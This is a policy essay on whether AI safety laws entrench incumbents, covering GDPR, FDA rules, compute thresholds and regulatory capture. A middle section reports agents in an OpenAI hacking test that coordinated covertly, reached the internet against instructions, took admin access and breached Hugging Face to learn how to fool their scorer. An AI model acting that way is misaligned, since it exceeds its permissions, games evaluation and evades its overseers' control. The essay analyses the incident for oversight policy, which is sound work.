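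Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, videos and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a French user, and recorded which vendors' systems each site contacted. One week after the regulation took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

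The sites mostly kept the big vendors. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Ten equal companies would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The index rose 17 percent for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

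The vendors' own compliance bills may not explain this. Johnson and his colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they offered a better product or less legal risk. An AI law could have a similar effect through customers. A hospital that believes an audited model carries less legal risk may buy from a large developer, even though the law exempts a small one from the audit. The small developer would then have to pay for an audit the law doesn't require or lose the sale.

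By the end of 2018, the overall number of vendors and the overall concentration index had returned to roughly their earlier levels, but advertising remained 6.3 percent more concentrated. Websites may have gone back to their old vendors because European regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery doesn't show that the harm to competition wears off by itself. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group of unaffected websites, so they place more weight on the sudden change in May than on the later recovery. They also didn't observe prices.

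Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) looked at newcomers more directly in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

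Many of the missing apps would have attracted few users, but some would have succeeded. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages half of all new apps also discourages many of the good ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40 percent. The researchers estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy. Comparing compliance costs with revenue leaves out this loss.

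The study has the same difficulty with comparisons, since the regulation left few apps untouched anywhere in the world. It counts apps, not companies, and one company may withdraw several. It also doesn't show that incumbents gained market share, although the apps launched after the regulation had more users on average. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend, so the regulation may have provided some of the intended protection.

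Evidence that the largest companies gained overall is rarer. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, provides some for the American drug industry. Companies had needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug since 1938, and amendments passed in 1962 required them to prove that it was effective as well as safe. Drug research might have become less productive in those years anyway, so Thomas used trends in the United Kingdom to estimate what would have happened without the American rules. He found that smaller firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms lost a little productivity, but the sales they gained from reduced competition apparently more than made up for it.

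Salop and Scheffman would predict this result, which comes from a rule with a real safety purpose. The estimate assumes that only FDA regulation made the two countries' industries diverge. It also doesn't measure how many patients the 1962 amendments protected from useless drugs, so it can't show whether the amendments were a mistake.

The privacy and drug rules cover a wider range of companies than most AI safety laws do. A two-person company with an app had to follow the GDPR, and a small drug company had to prove its drug worked just as a large one did. The effects of these rules are good evidence against an AI law that applies to every developer, but weaker evidence about one that applies to ten companies.

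### Thresholds in enacted AI laws

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has two thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. The others must still report serious safety incidents and publish some basic information about new models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, combines the same two figures after amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

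For a company at or above the $500 million revenue threshold, the illustrative $2 million audit would cost at most 0.4 percent of revenue. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a startup with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would fall below the threshold, however capable its model was.

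The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The company can contest the presumption, but low revenue doesn't exempt it. If the presumption stands, the company has to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. A young company with one very large model and few customers could therefore face these duties in Europe while avoiding the heaviest ones in California. The European threshold favours incumbents more when measured by cost relative to revenue.

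*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a threshold based on spending, for example covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. This would include a rich startup with no revenue but exempt small companies. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and evasion would be easy to notice with so few companies at the frontier.

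### Whether thresholds answer the objection

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argued that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford the independent testing Amodei had proposed, and that a ten-person startup could not comply with a complex set of rules. He gave no figures for the cost of testing or compliance.

A high threshold is a good answer to the concern about the ten-person startup. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and only five to ten American firms produce them. A $2 million audit adds 0.4 percent to the cost of a $500 million system. A company that can't afford the audit can't afford the chips and electricity to produce the system either, so it would be kept out of the frontier market even without the law. If Miller's startup builds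 an app on somebody else's model, a law that covers only frontier developers imposes no requirements on it.

This answer may not last if the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose that training with 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and that the price of computing halves every two years. In six years the same training would cost $12.5 million, and the law would cover companies that no legislator had in mind. A $2 million audit would then add 16 percent to the cost. California's legislators tried to address this in Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. A threshold in dollars doesn't fall with the price of computing, and the revenue threshold in Senate Bill 53 similarly protects small companies from that bill's heaviest duties.

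Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. In September 2024, shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in Senate Bill 1047, but it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A developer near the threshold also has to know which computation counts towards it. The developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway, and states could differ on whether to include those operations. Even an exempt company may need lawyers and engineers to prove that it is exempt, which is another fixed cost.

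Legislatures can also change a threshold after passing the law. Incumbents that accept a high threshold today could later ask for a lower one, so someone judging a bill should check who can lower it and what they must show first. Raising the threshold has risks too. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, that a law aimed at the largest companies would then miss much of the danger, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. The threshold that does least harm to competition may leave out some of the developers that most worry the law's supporters.

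Miller's concern about open-weight models is harder to dismiss. The developer of such a model lets anyone download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computers, so it may be unable to monitor misuse or withdraw the model after release. If a law requires either, the developer can't comply at any price, and comparing cost with revenue won't measure this burden. The same is true if a government can block a release and considers openness itself the danger.

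The law would also affect businesses that build on open models, even though it never mentions them. If the developer stops releasing its parameters, these businesses would have to switch to another open model or buy access to a closed one. Miller predicts that they would end up as customers of companies like Anthropic, which seems plausible for a law that restricts open release.

Some of these businesses could also come under the law directly. California's count of operations includes the computing power a developer uses to modify an earlier model. European Commission guidelines treat a business as the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Few small companies come close to that threshold today, because adapting a model usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to create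 it. But companies now use more computing power in the later stages of training, and cheaper computing would make the threshold easier to reach.

Mehta suggests replacing a single threshold with requirements that grow with a system's capability and reach, so that small and open-source projects avoid heavy compliance. Requirements would then rise more gradually, but someone would have to score autonomy and reach, which are harder to verify than revenue. Mehta offers the design as something to test in a pilot.

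### Advantage without capture

Even if the four steps show that a rule strongly favours incumbents, that doesn't prove the incumbents captured the regulator. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, showed this with a mathematical model of drug approval. In the basic version of his model, large firms do better even though all firms have the same political influence and make equally good products, and the regulator cares only about the benefits of new drugs and its reputation for protecting the public.

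The regulator watches a series of trials and has to decide when it has seen enough. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true rate of harm and σz(t) is random variation. Early on, luck can make a dangerous drug look safe. Approving it would damage the regulator's reputation and would be costly to undo, so the regulator waits until the estimated danger is low enough to outweigh the value of learning more. Once it is fairly sure of its estimate, it has less to gain from waiting.

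Large firms submit more drugs, and the regulator learns something about the firm from each one. It therefore starts the next review with less uncertainty and, if it approves the drug, tends to do so sooner. This holds even though the regulator in Carpenter's model does not dislike uncertainty for its own sake. Up to a point, even a familiar firm with a worse than average safety record can get a drug approved faster than an unknown firm with identical trial results.

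Firms that reach a market first have another advantage. Patients with no treatment press the regulator to approve one, but Carpenter assumes that they stop once they have a drug that works. If the first drug for a disease cures half of the patients, an equally good second drug can cure only half of the rest, or a quarter of the original number, so the regulator has less reason to hurry. Large firms often enter new markets first because they can better afford the cost of entry, and they can also survive a delay that would ruin a startup.

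Carpenter reports that a 1995 study by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that reviews were shorter for firms that submitted more drugs. This result can't settle whether the regulator was captured, because we would expect it from either a captured regulator or an honest one that learns from experience.

When Carpenter allows firms in his model to differ in political influence, influence makes the early firm's advantage larger. The model therefore does not rule out capture, which can add to the effect of ordinary learning. The model also assumes that firms keep submitting drugs at the same rate however strict the regulator is, which Carpenter calls its main limitation. In reality, a small firm that expects a long wait may never apply.

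For AI, the argument applies most directly to laws that require approval before release. An official or independent assessor who has examined five of a company's models will know its methods and may need less time with the sixth. A new company could face a longer wait with less money to sustain it, even if everyone involved was honest. A law that only requires companies to publish information does not make them wait for approval.

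To show regulatory capture, a critic needs evidence beyond the advantage a rule gives incumbents, such as a record of a company drafting a clause that shuts out competitors without making anyone safer.

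## Checking that the rule reduces the danger

A rule can be cheap, exempt every small company and still prevent nothing. Four questions help to find out whether a bill would make a catastrophe less likely:

1. Which harm would the rule prevent?
2. By what steps would it make that harm less likely?
3. Does it apply to the companies that create most of the danger?
4. Does the evidence for it come from people who don't gain from it?

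Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to register with a government office and report how much computing power it uses. The developers go on training, testing and guarding their models as before, so accidents are no less likely. A register might help inspectors decide which developers to visit, but the inspections would then be what reduces the danger, so supporters of a bill without inspections can't count that benefit.

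Now suppose the law makes a developer submit each frontier model to an independent assessor before the company's own staff put it to work. This requirement is aimed at loss of control, in which a model gets around the developer's restrictions, spreads to other computers and keeps acting after people try to stop it. For the law to prevent that, the test has to reveal the problem, somebody has to hold the model back, and the developer's repair has to work. The cut in the probability of catastrophe is roughly

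Δp = p × a × d × h × f

where p is the probability of a catastrophe of this kind, a is the share of it that comes from companies under the law, d is the chance that the test reveals the problem, h is the chance that someone then holds the model back, and f is the chance that the repair works.

As an invented example, let p be 100 in 100,000, a be 80 percent, and the other three be 50 percent each. The cut is then 10 in 100,000, which is above the break-even of 6 in 100,000 in the earlier illustration. If the assessor can only write a report, and developers hold back a model after one bad report in ten, the cut falls to 2 in 100,000 and the law isn't worth its cost. Under the registration law, nobody tests anything, so d is zero and so is the cut.

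### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

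The trouble had started two months earlier. On May 12, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, the system from which agents installed software. By May 26 an agent had used Artifactory to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed, and by June 26 agents had administrator access to Artifactory. In early July Artifactory failed under load, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, but the agents had a new message board by July 8.

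OpenAI then invited in three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers can keep control of AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the trouble came from agents given problems they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 problems, and these made up 93 percent of the problems discussed on the board.

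Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any problem, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to get the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so the attack gained them nothing.

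On July 11 and 12, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and collect passwords and keys. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, and on July 20 its staff found that their own agents were responsible. In late May, an internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating.

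### What critics say the intrusion shows

Townhall, a conservative news site, quoted Akhil Verghese, the founder of an AI software company, as saying that the agents "did exactly what they were told to do" and that OpenAI had failed to contain them. Security specialists also faulted OpenAI, but they didn't excuse the agents. The main lessons in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) are about missed warnings, poor monitoring and weak governance. Other researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

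Verghese is right that the incident can be explained without a machine rebellion. But the agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and some of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized before doing it anyway. Townhall also claims that engineers recognized what was happening and let the test continue, but by OpenAI's account, the company missed earlier signs and didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. The argument over blame matters less for judging a bill than it seems, because a law can require better containment whether the fault lies with the engineers or the model.

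Townhall adds that existing laws on negligence, cybersecurity and product liability can handle many of these problems. They might handle this incident, because the agents obtained limited private data and Hugging Face still exists and can sue. The intrusion is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days without noticing, but much weaker evidence about extinction. A supporter who cites it as evidence of extinction risk needs to explain what would make the next failure impossible to stop.

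### Which requirement would have helped

A duty to test models before release would probably have done nothing to prevent the attack. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The other 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public, with some of its safeguards switched off. According to METR's *Updates*, the nonprofit had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before the agents set up their new board. METR had warned in January 2025 that pre-release testing does not adequately manage the risk.

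Testing before internal use would at least have covered the research model. But the forbidden communication began during training, before there was a finished model to assess, and the breach happened during a test. An assessor who wanted to measure the model's hacking ability might have run ExploitGym too. A law that requires such tests but doesn't require safe conditions for them could cause the kind of accident it was supposed to prevent.

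The requirement that best fits the incident is continuous monitoring during training and testing, along with isolated test computers and someone with the authority to stop a run. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably a best case, because the company made the estimate after studying the incident and had tuned some of its monitoring to the behavior involved. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get. A developer has to turn off some safeguards to measure what a model could do without them, but it can keep more of them on than OpenAI did.

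Such a rule would cover much of today's danger if it applied to the largest developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR had also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The rule's coverage may not last, because OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

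### The dispute over METR's independence

Everyone who described the intrusion had something at stake. OpenAI could gain from looking responsible, so its admissions of failure deserve more trust than its assurances about new monitors. On July 29, Hugging Face published its own technical account, with code and records from its systems, which confirms the break-in without relying on OpenAI's word. The number of agents and their reasons for attacking are harder to confirm, because that evidence came from OpenAI and reached the public mostly through METR.

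The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, partly funds METR and that this funding ties METR to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its public donor list includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. The list doesn't name Open Philanthropy, but it ends with "many others", so Open Philanthropy could still be a donor. In 2022, Open Philanthropy did recommend about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team before becoming a separate organization in 2023. Some METR staff have also worked at Open Philanthropy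 or in research groups close to it.

METR's rules have become stricter. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, including about $400,000 worth from OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. That amount equals less than 1 percent of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

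The alleged ties don't cast much doubt on the Hugging Face findings, since an evaluator friendly to Anthropic would have little reason to protect OpenAI. The ties matter more when METR reviews Anthropic's safety reports, which it has done several times. METR also has an interest that the magazine doesn't mention, because a law requiring outside testing would increase demand for organizations like it. Readers can therefore give more weight to METR's factual findings than to its opinion that such testing is needed.

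Critics on LessWrong worried instead that METR was too dependent on OpenAI. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, they objected that OpenAI had limited the investigators to certain dates and seven questions, which left out the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The investigators could not run the main model and had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol's reviews often favored the agents. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

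These objections are stronger because the investigators confirm most of the facts. Wijk and colleagues write that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. OpenAI also let them return twice and gave them more than a thousand additional transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the data. The report is valuable evidence, but the investigators need OpenAI's permission to write another.

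### What independence would require

The critics on LessWrong want something like the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. An airline can't choose the board's investigators, tell them which days to examine or edit their report. For AI, a law would have to give assessors the right to run the model, read the records and interview staff. They would also need to be free to choose their own questions and publish their answers, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which trade secrets or security details to withhold.

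Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. This conflict is more direct than anything the magazine alleges about METR, because Accenture could lose its contract. If all large developers had to pay a fee into a common fund, and a public body used it to hire assessors, the assessors would have less incentive to please the companies they evaluate.

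An independent assessor won't help without an agreed standard to apply. Andrew Strait, who recently left the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI, unlike aviation or finance, has no universal standards for safety testing. A developer could therefore choose an assessor with easy tests. Licensing assessors, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would do, might prevent the worst cases.

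### How a rule can raise the risk

A safety rule may move dangerous work to developers it doesn't cover. Suppose a rule lowers the risk from each covered project by 10 percent, but a project that moves abroad or to an exempt company becomes three times as risky as it was before the rule. If 5 percent of projects move, the total risk is slightly higher than without the rule. This is a reason to prefer duties that cost a developer less than moving would, and to ask where the work would go.

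A rule can reward paperwork. If an official checks whether a company has a 200-page safety plan, the company will assign its safety staff to write one, leaving them less time to study its models. Required tests have a similar weakness, because a developer can train a model to pass them without making it safer.

Defensive research can also suffer. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, the restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models reportedly kept it from using them, so it turned to GLM, an open model. The METR team had the same problem with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters until OpenAI switched them off. Company policies caused both problems, but a law requiring everyone to use such filters would make the problems worse. A simpler lesson is that a law needs a quick exception for people responding to an attack, though The American Conservative concludes that Anthropic wants its customers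 disarmed.

In the 2023 LessWrong essay "Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk", 1a3orn argues that such effects are likely. 1a3orn expects that lawmakers will mostly target the wrong problems and that safety staff will have to follow them. Officials, in this view, will favor work that is easy to understand and measure over odd research that might matter more. 1a3orn also argues that heavy rules will push development beyond the regulator's reach, and that the companies that advance AI fastest will gain the most power, a danger Howard also raised.

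These are good reasons to expect some rules to fail, but they don't show that most will. Defenders of regulation point out that flying remains extremely safe, even though the Boeing 737 Max crashes exposed a regulator that was too close to the manufacturer. The Hugging Face incident partly counters the first argument. OpenAI's safety staff had built useful monitors, but the company left them off where they were most needed. A rule requiring monitoring during high-risk tests would have supported their work rather than distracting them from it. The argument about easily measured work is harder to answer, because a legislature has to spell out what it wants, and nobody yet knows how to spell out "make the model safe".

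### Whether disclosure and audits change what developers do

California's disclosure law has applied only since January 2026, and New York's hasn't taken effect yet, so there has been little time to compare developers before and after. Most of the evidence comes from audits that companies agreed to. In March 2026 METR announced that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October 2025 it described what it had recommended on OpenAI's safety experiments for its open models and how OpenAI followed up. These cases suggest that outsiders find problems the developer has missed, and that companies sometimes respond. But a company that resents a compulsory audit may be less helpful than these volunteers.

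OpenAI made the largest recent change after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and OpenAI had found itself responsible. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at Sol's level or above use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training. These responses show that exposure and embarrassment can lead a developer to change its practices, but not that a published safety plan would have done the same.

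Reporting duties may also miss the most useful warnings. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, points out that American lawmakers have not yet worked out how to handle serious incidents in training and testing that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had been required to report the first forbidden internet access in May, a regulator would have had about six weeks' notice of the breach. The report would have helped only if the regulator had acted on it, since a team inside OpenAI saw the same warning in May and the testing continued.

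## What companies' support and opposition show

Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023 and argued against government approval of new models two years later. If a large developer's support proved that a rule was self-serving, the verdict on licensing would have changed with his position, even though the arguments for and against it had hardly changed. A company's position mostly reflects what it expects to gain or lose. It is still evidence about the rule, but it is weaker than people on either side tend to assume and falls far short of proving capture.

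### A standard of proof for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They compare the usual evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police would want to question the son, but a jury couldn't convict him because of the argument alone. Anyone who alleges capture should, in their view, show three things:

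1. A model of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, aimed at this shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A "model" here is a stated account of what would serve the public, and it must be possible to show that the account is wrong. "The public is safer if every frontier developer has to test its AI models for the ability to escape control" meets this standard, because a critic could show that the tests miss the danger. Defining the public interest as whatever large companies oppose does not, because someone who uses that definition can never be wrong.

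Suppose a bill lets any competent laboratory assess frontier models. After meeting with the largest developer, the committee limits the work to assessors with five years' experience of such models, nearly all of whom already work for that developer. A critic argues that the extra experience doesn't help assessors find dangers, a claim that test results could refute. She points to the change between drafts and to an email in which the developer proposes the new wording and says it will delay rivals. This case would meet the standard. Without the email, it would only be suspicious, since the committee might have wanted experienced assessors for its own reasons.

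Carpenter and Moss insist that capture requires intent because companies can gain from a rule without having captured anyone, as Carpenter's model of drug approval showed. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. They also doubt Viscusi's account of the cotton dust standard as a barrier to newcomers, because the standard may have survived through inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American rules. They list Thomas's study of drug companies among works that infer too much from correlations. Their criticism applies to the conclusion that somebody arranged the incumbents' advantage, not to his measurement of it.

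Candid private statements can be weaker evidence of regulatory capture than they seem. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only one interested observer's prediction, and showing capture also requires evidence of what the commission did. A leaked message in which an AI executive boasted that a bill would crush startups would also be only a prediction.

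Few cases meet the standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's airline example, probably comes closest in American history, but they see reason for doubt even there. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), a chapter of the same book, adds that several generations of research have found policies that match an industry's wishes, but few studies have ruled out other explanations. An essay in ProMarket suggests measuring agencies' decisions against an agreed index of capture, but acknowledges that nobody yet has the metrics or enough unbiased people to apply them.

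The standard can clear guilty companies, because the evidence of intent is usually in their own files. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss real cases, but think that false diagnoses are currently far more common. A legislator can't wait for those files to become public, but she needs the proof less than it appears, because proof of capture wouldn't settle her vote. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a completely different one, and weak if the industry has reduced the rule's benefits but the rule still does more good than harm. Suppose the bill would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20 in 100,000, and the amendment about assessors reduces that to 10. If the bill breaks even at 6 in 100,000, this is weak capture. The legislator should try to remove the amendment, but vote for the bill even if she fails.

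### How much an endorsement should change the estimate

A company's position on a rule can be a clue to whether the rule is protective or self-serving, but it is not proof. How strong a clue it is depends on how much more often incumbents support self-serving rules than protective ones.

In this illustration, a rule is protective if it reduces the risk enough to justify its costs, and self-serving if it mainly shields incumbents from competition. A legislator initially thinks the two are equally likely. Incumbents support 40 percent of protective rules and 80 percent of self-serving ones. Nobody has measured the real percentages.

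Out of 200 bills, 100 of each type, the incumbents support 40 protective bills and 80 self-serving ones. Only 40 of the 120 bills they support are protective, so their support lowers the probability that a bill is protective from 50 percent to 33 percent. They oppose 60 protective bills and 20 self-serving ones, so their opposition raises it to 75 percent. In terms of odds,

odds after support = odds before × (0.4 / 0.8)

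odds after opposition = odds before × (0.6 / 0.2)

Incumbents' support halves the odds that a rule is protective, and their opposition triples them, whatever the starting odds. If a legislator has already studied a bill's thresholds and requirements and is 90 percent sure that it is protective, her confidence should fall only to 82 percent when she hears that incumbents support it. It therefore makes sense to read the bill before the press releases. If incumbents supported protective and self-serving rules equally often, their support should not change her confidence at all.

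Incumbents often disagree with each other. If two of them decide independently, at the same rates as before, the results are:

| Positions of the two incumbents | Probability that the rule is protective |
|---|---|
| Both support it | 20% |
| One supports it, one opposes it | 60% |
| Both oppose it | 90% |

If one company supports the rule and the other opposes it, the estimate rises slightly, because opposition is the stronger clue in this example. But companies rarely decide independently, since they belong to the same trade associations and read each other's statements. If the second company copies the first, its endorsement adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 33 percent.

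A split can also mean that the rule serves one incumbent at the expense of another. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to write its existing practices into law, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up and it does not. Suppose that all self-serving rules are of this kind, and that the favored company supports 80 percent of them and its rival only 20 percent. The favored company then supports the rule and its rival opposes it in 64 percent of self-serving cases but only 24 percent of protective ones. Under these assumptions, the split lowers the estimated probability that the rule is protective to 27 percent, instead of raising it to 60 percent as before.

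To interpret a split, we therefore need to know what each company was already doing. When Anthropic cautiously approved California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, both it and OpenAI had already published safety policies of the kind that the bill required. Anthropic's approval seems to fit the staffer's explanation, but OpenAI opposed the bill.

The example also leaves out rules that help nobody. Suppose there are 300 bills, of which 100 are protective, 100 are self-serving and 100 are expensive and useless, and that incumbents oppose 90 of the useless ones. They then oppose 170 bills in total, including 60 protective and 20 self-serving ones. Protective bills make up 35 percent of the bills they oppose, barely more than their 33 percent share of all bills, while the self-serving share falls from 33 percent to 12 percent. Opposition from the largest developers is good evidence that they didn't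 write a bill for themselves, but it may be almost no evidence that the bill works, so supporters of safety laws are mistaken when they treat it as a reason to favor a bill.

### What research on AI companies' influence has found

Research on AI is still far from showing how often companies actually support safety rules. It records what experts believe, what journalists report and what companies submit to agencies.

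Most of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Two of those three doubted it was happening. An economist at a think tank said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. An executive at a think tank thought developers weren't yet trying to build barriers because they hadn't turned their models into successful businesses.

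The executive's reason no longer applies, now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public in the largest offering on record. The sample is also small and excludes anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so it reflects outsiders' views of the companies. Most of the experts didn't think that American AI policy had been captured at that point, but very little such policy existed then.

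The AI Accountability Lab used press reports to study how companies influence policy. It listed 27 mechanisms of influence, checked the list against 25 articles and then applied it to 75 more from Reuters. The two most common categories among the 249 instances it found were the shaping of public debate and "elusion of law", the lab's term for violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

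All three are arguments for less regulation, so the results fit the experts' fear of weak rules better than Stigler's account of an industry seeking strict ones. But some of the 249 instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a company that violates copyright law doesn't change any policy by doing so. Newspapers also cover public fights more readily than quiet amendments, so a company that wanted a clause against its competitors might never appear in such a count.

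One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else has the resources to match. American agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and open questions, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests related to AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

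Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But a company that can call the right official may not need to cite sources in its comments. The study measured what commenters supplied but not how agencies used it, and earlier research that it cites found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may be relying on their associations to make documented arguments. The study also covers only federal agencies, whereas the main American AI safety laws have come from state legislatures.

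### Drafts, private positions and money

A company gives up almost nothing by publicly endorsing a rule. Comparing drafts is more informative because it shows what the company wanted changed. One of the European experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company can praise the Act and still work for both changes. Requests for stricter rules, such as a lower threshold, a license or a longer list of compulsory documents, would suggest that an incumbent wants to shut out competitors.

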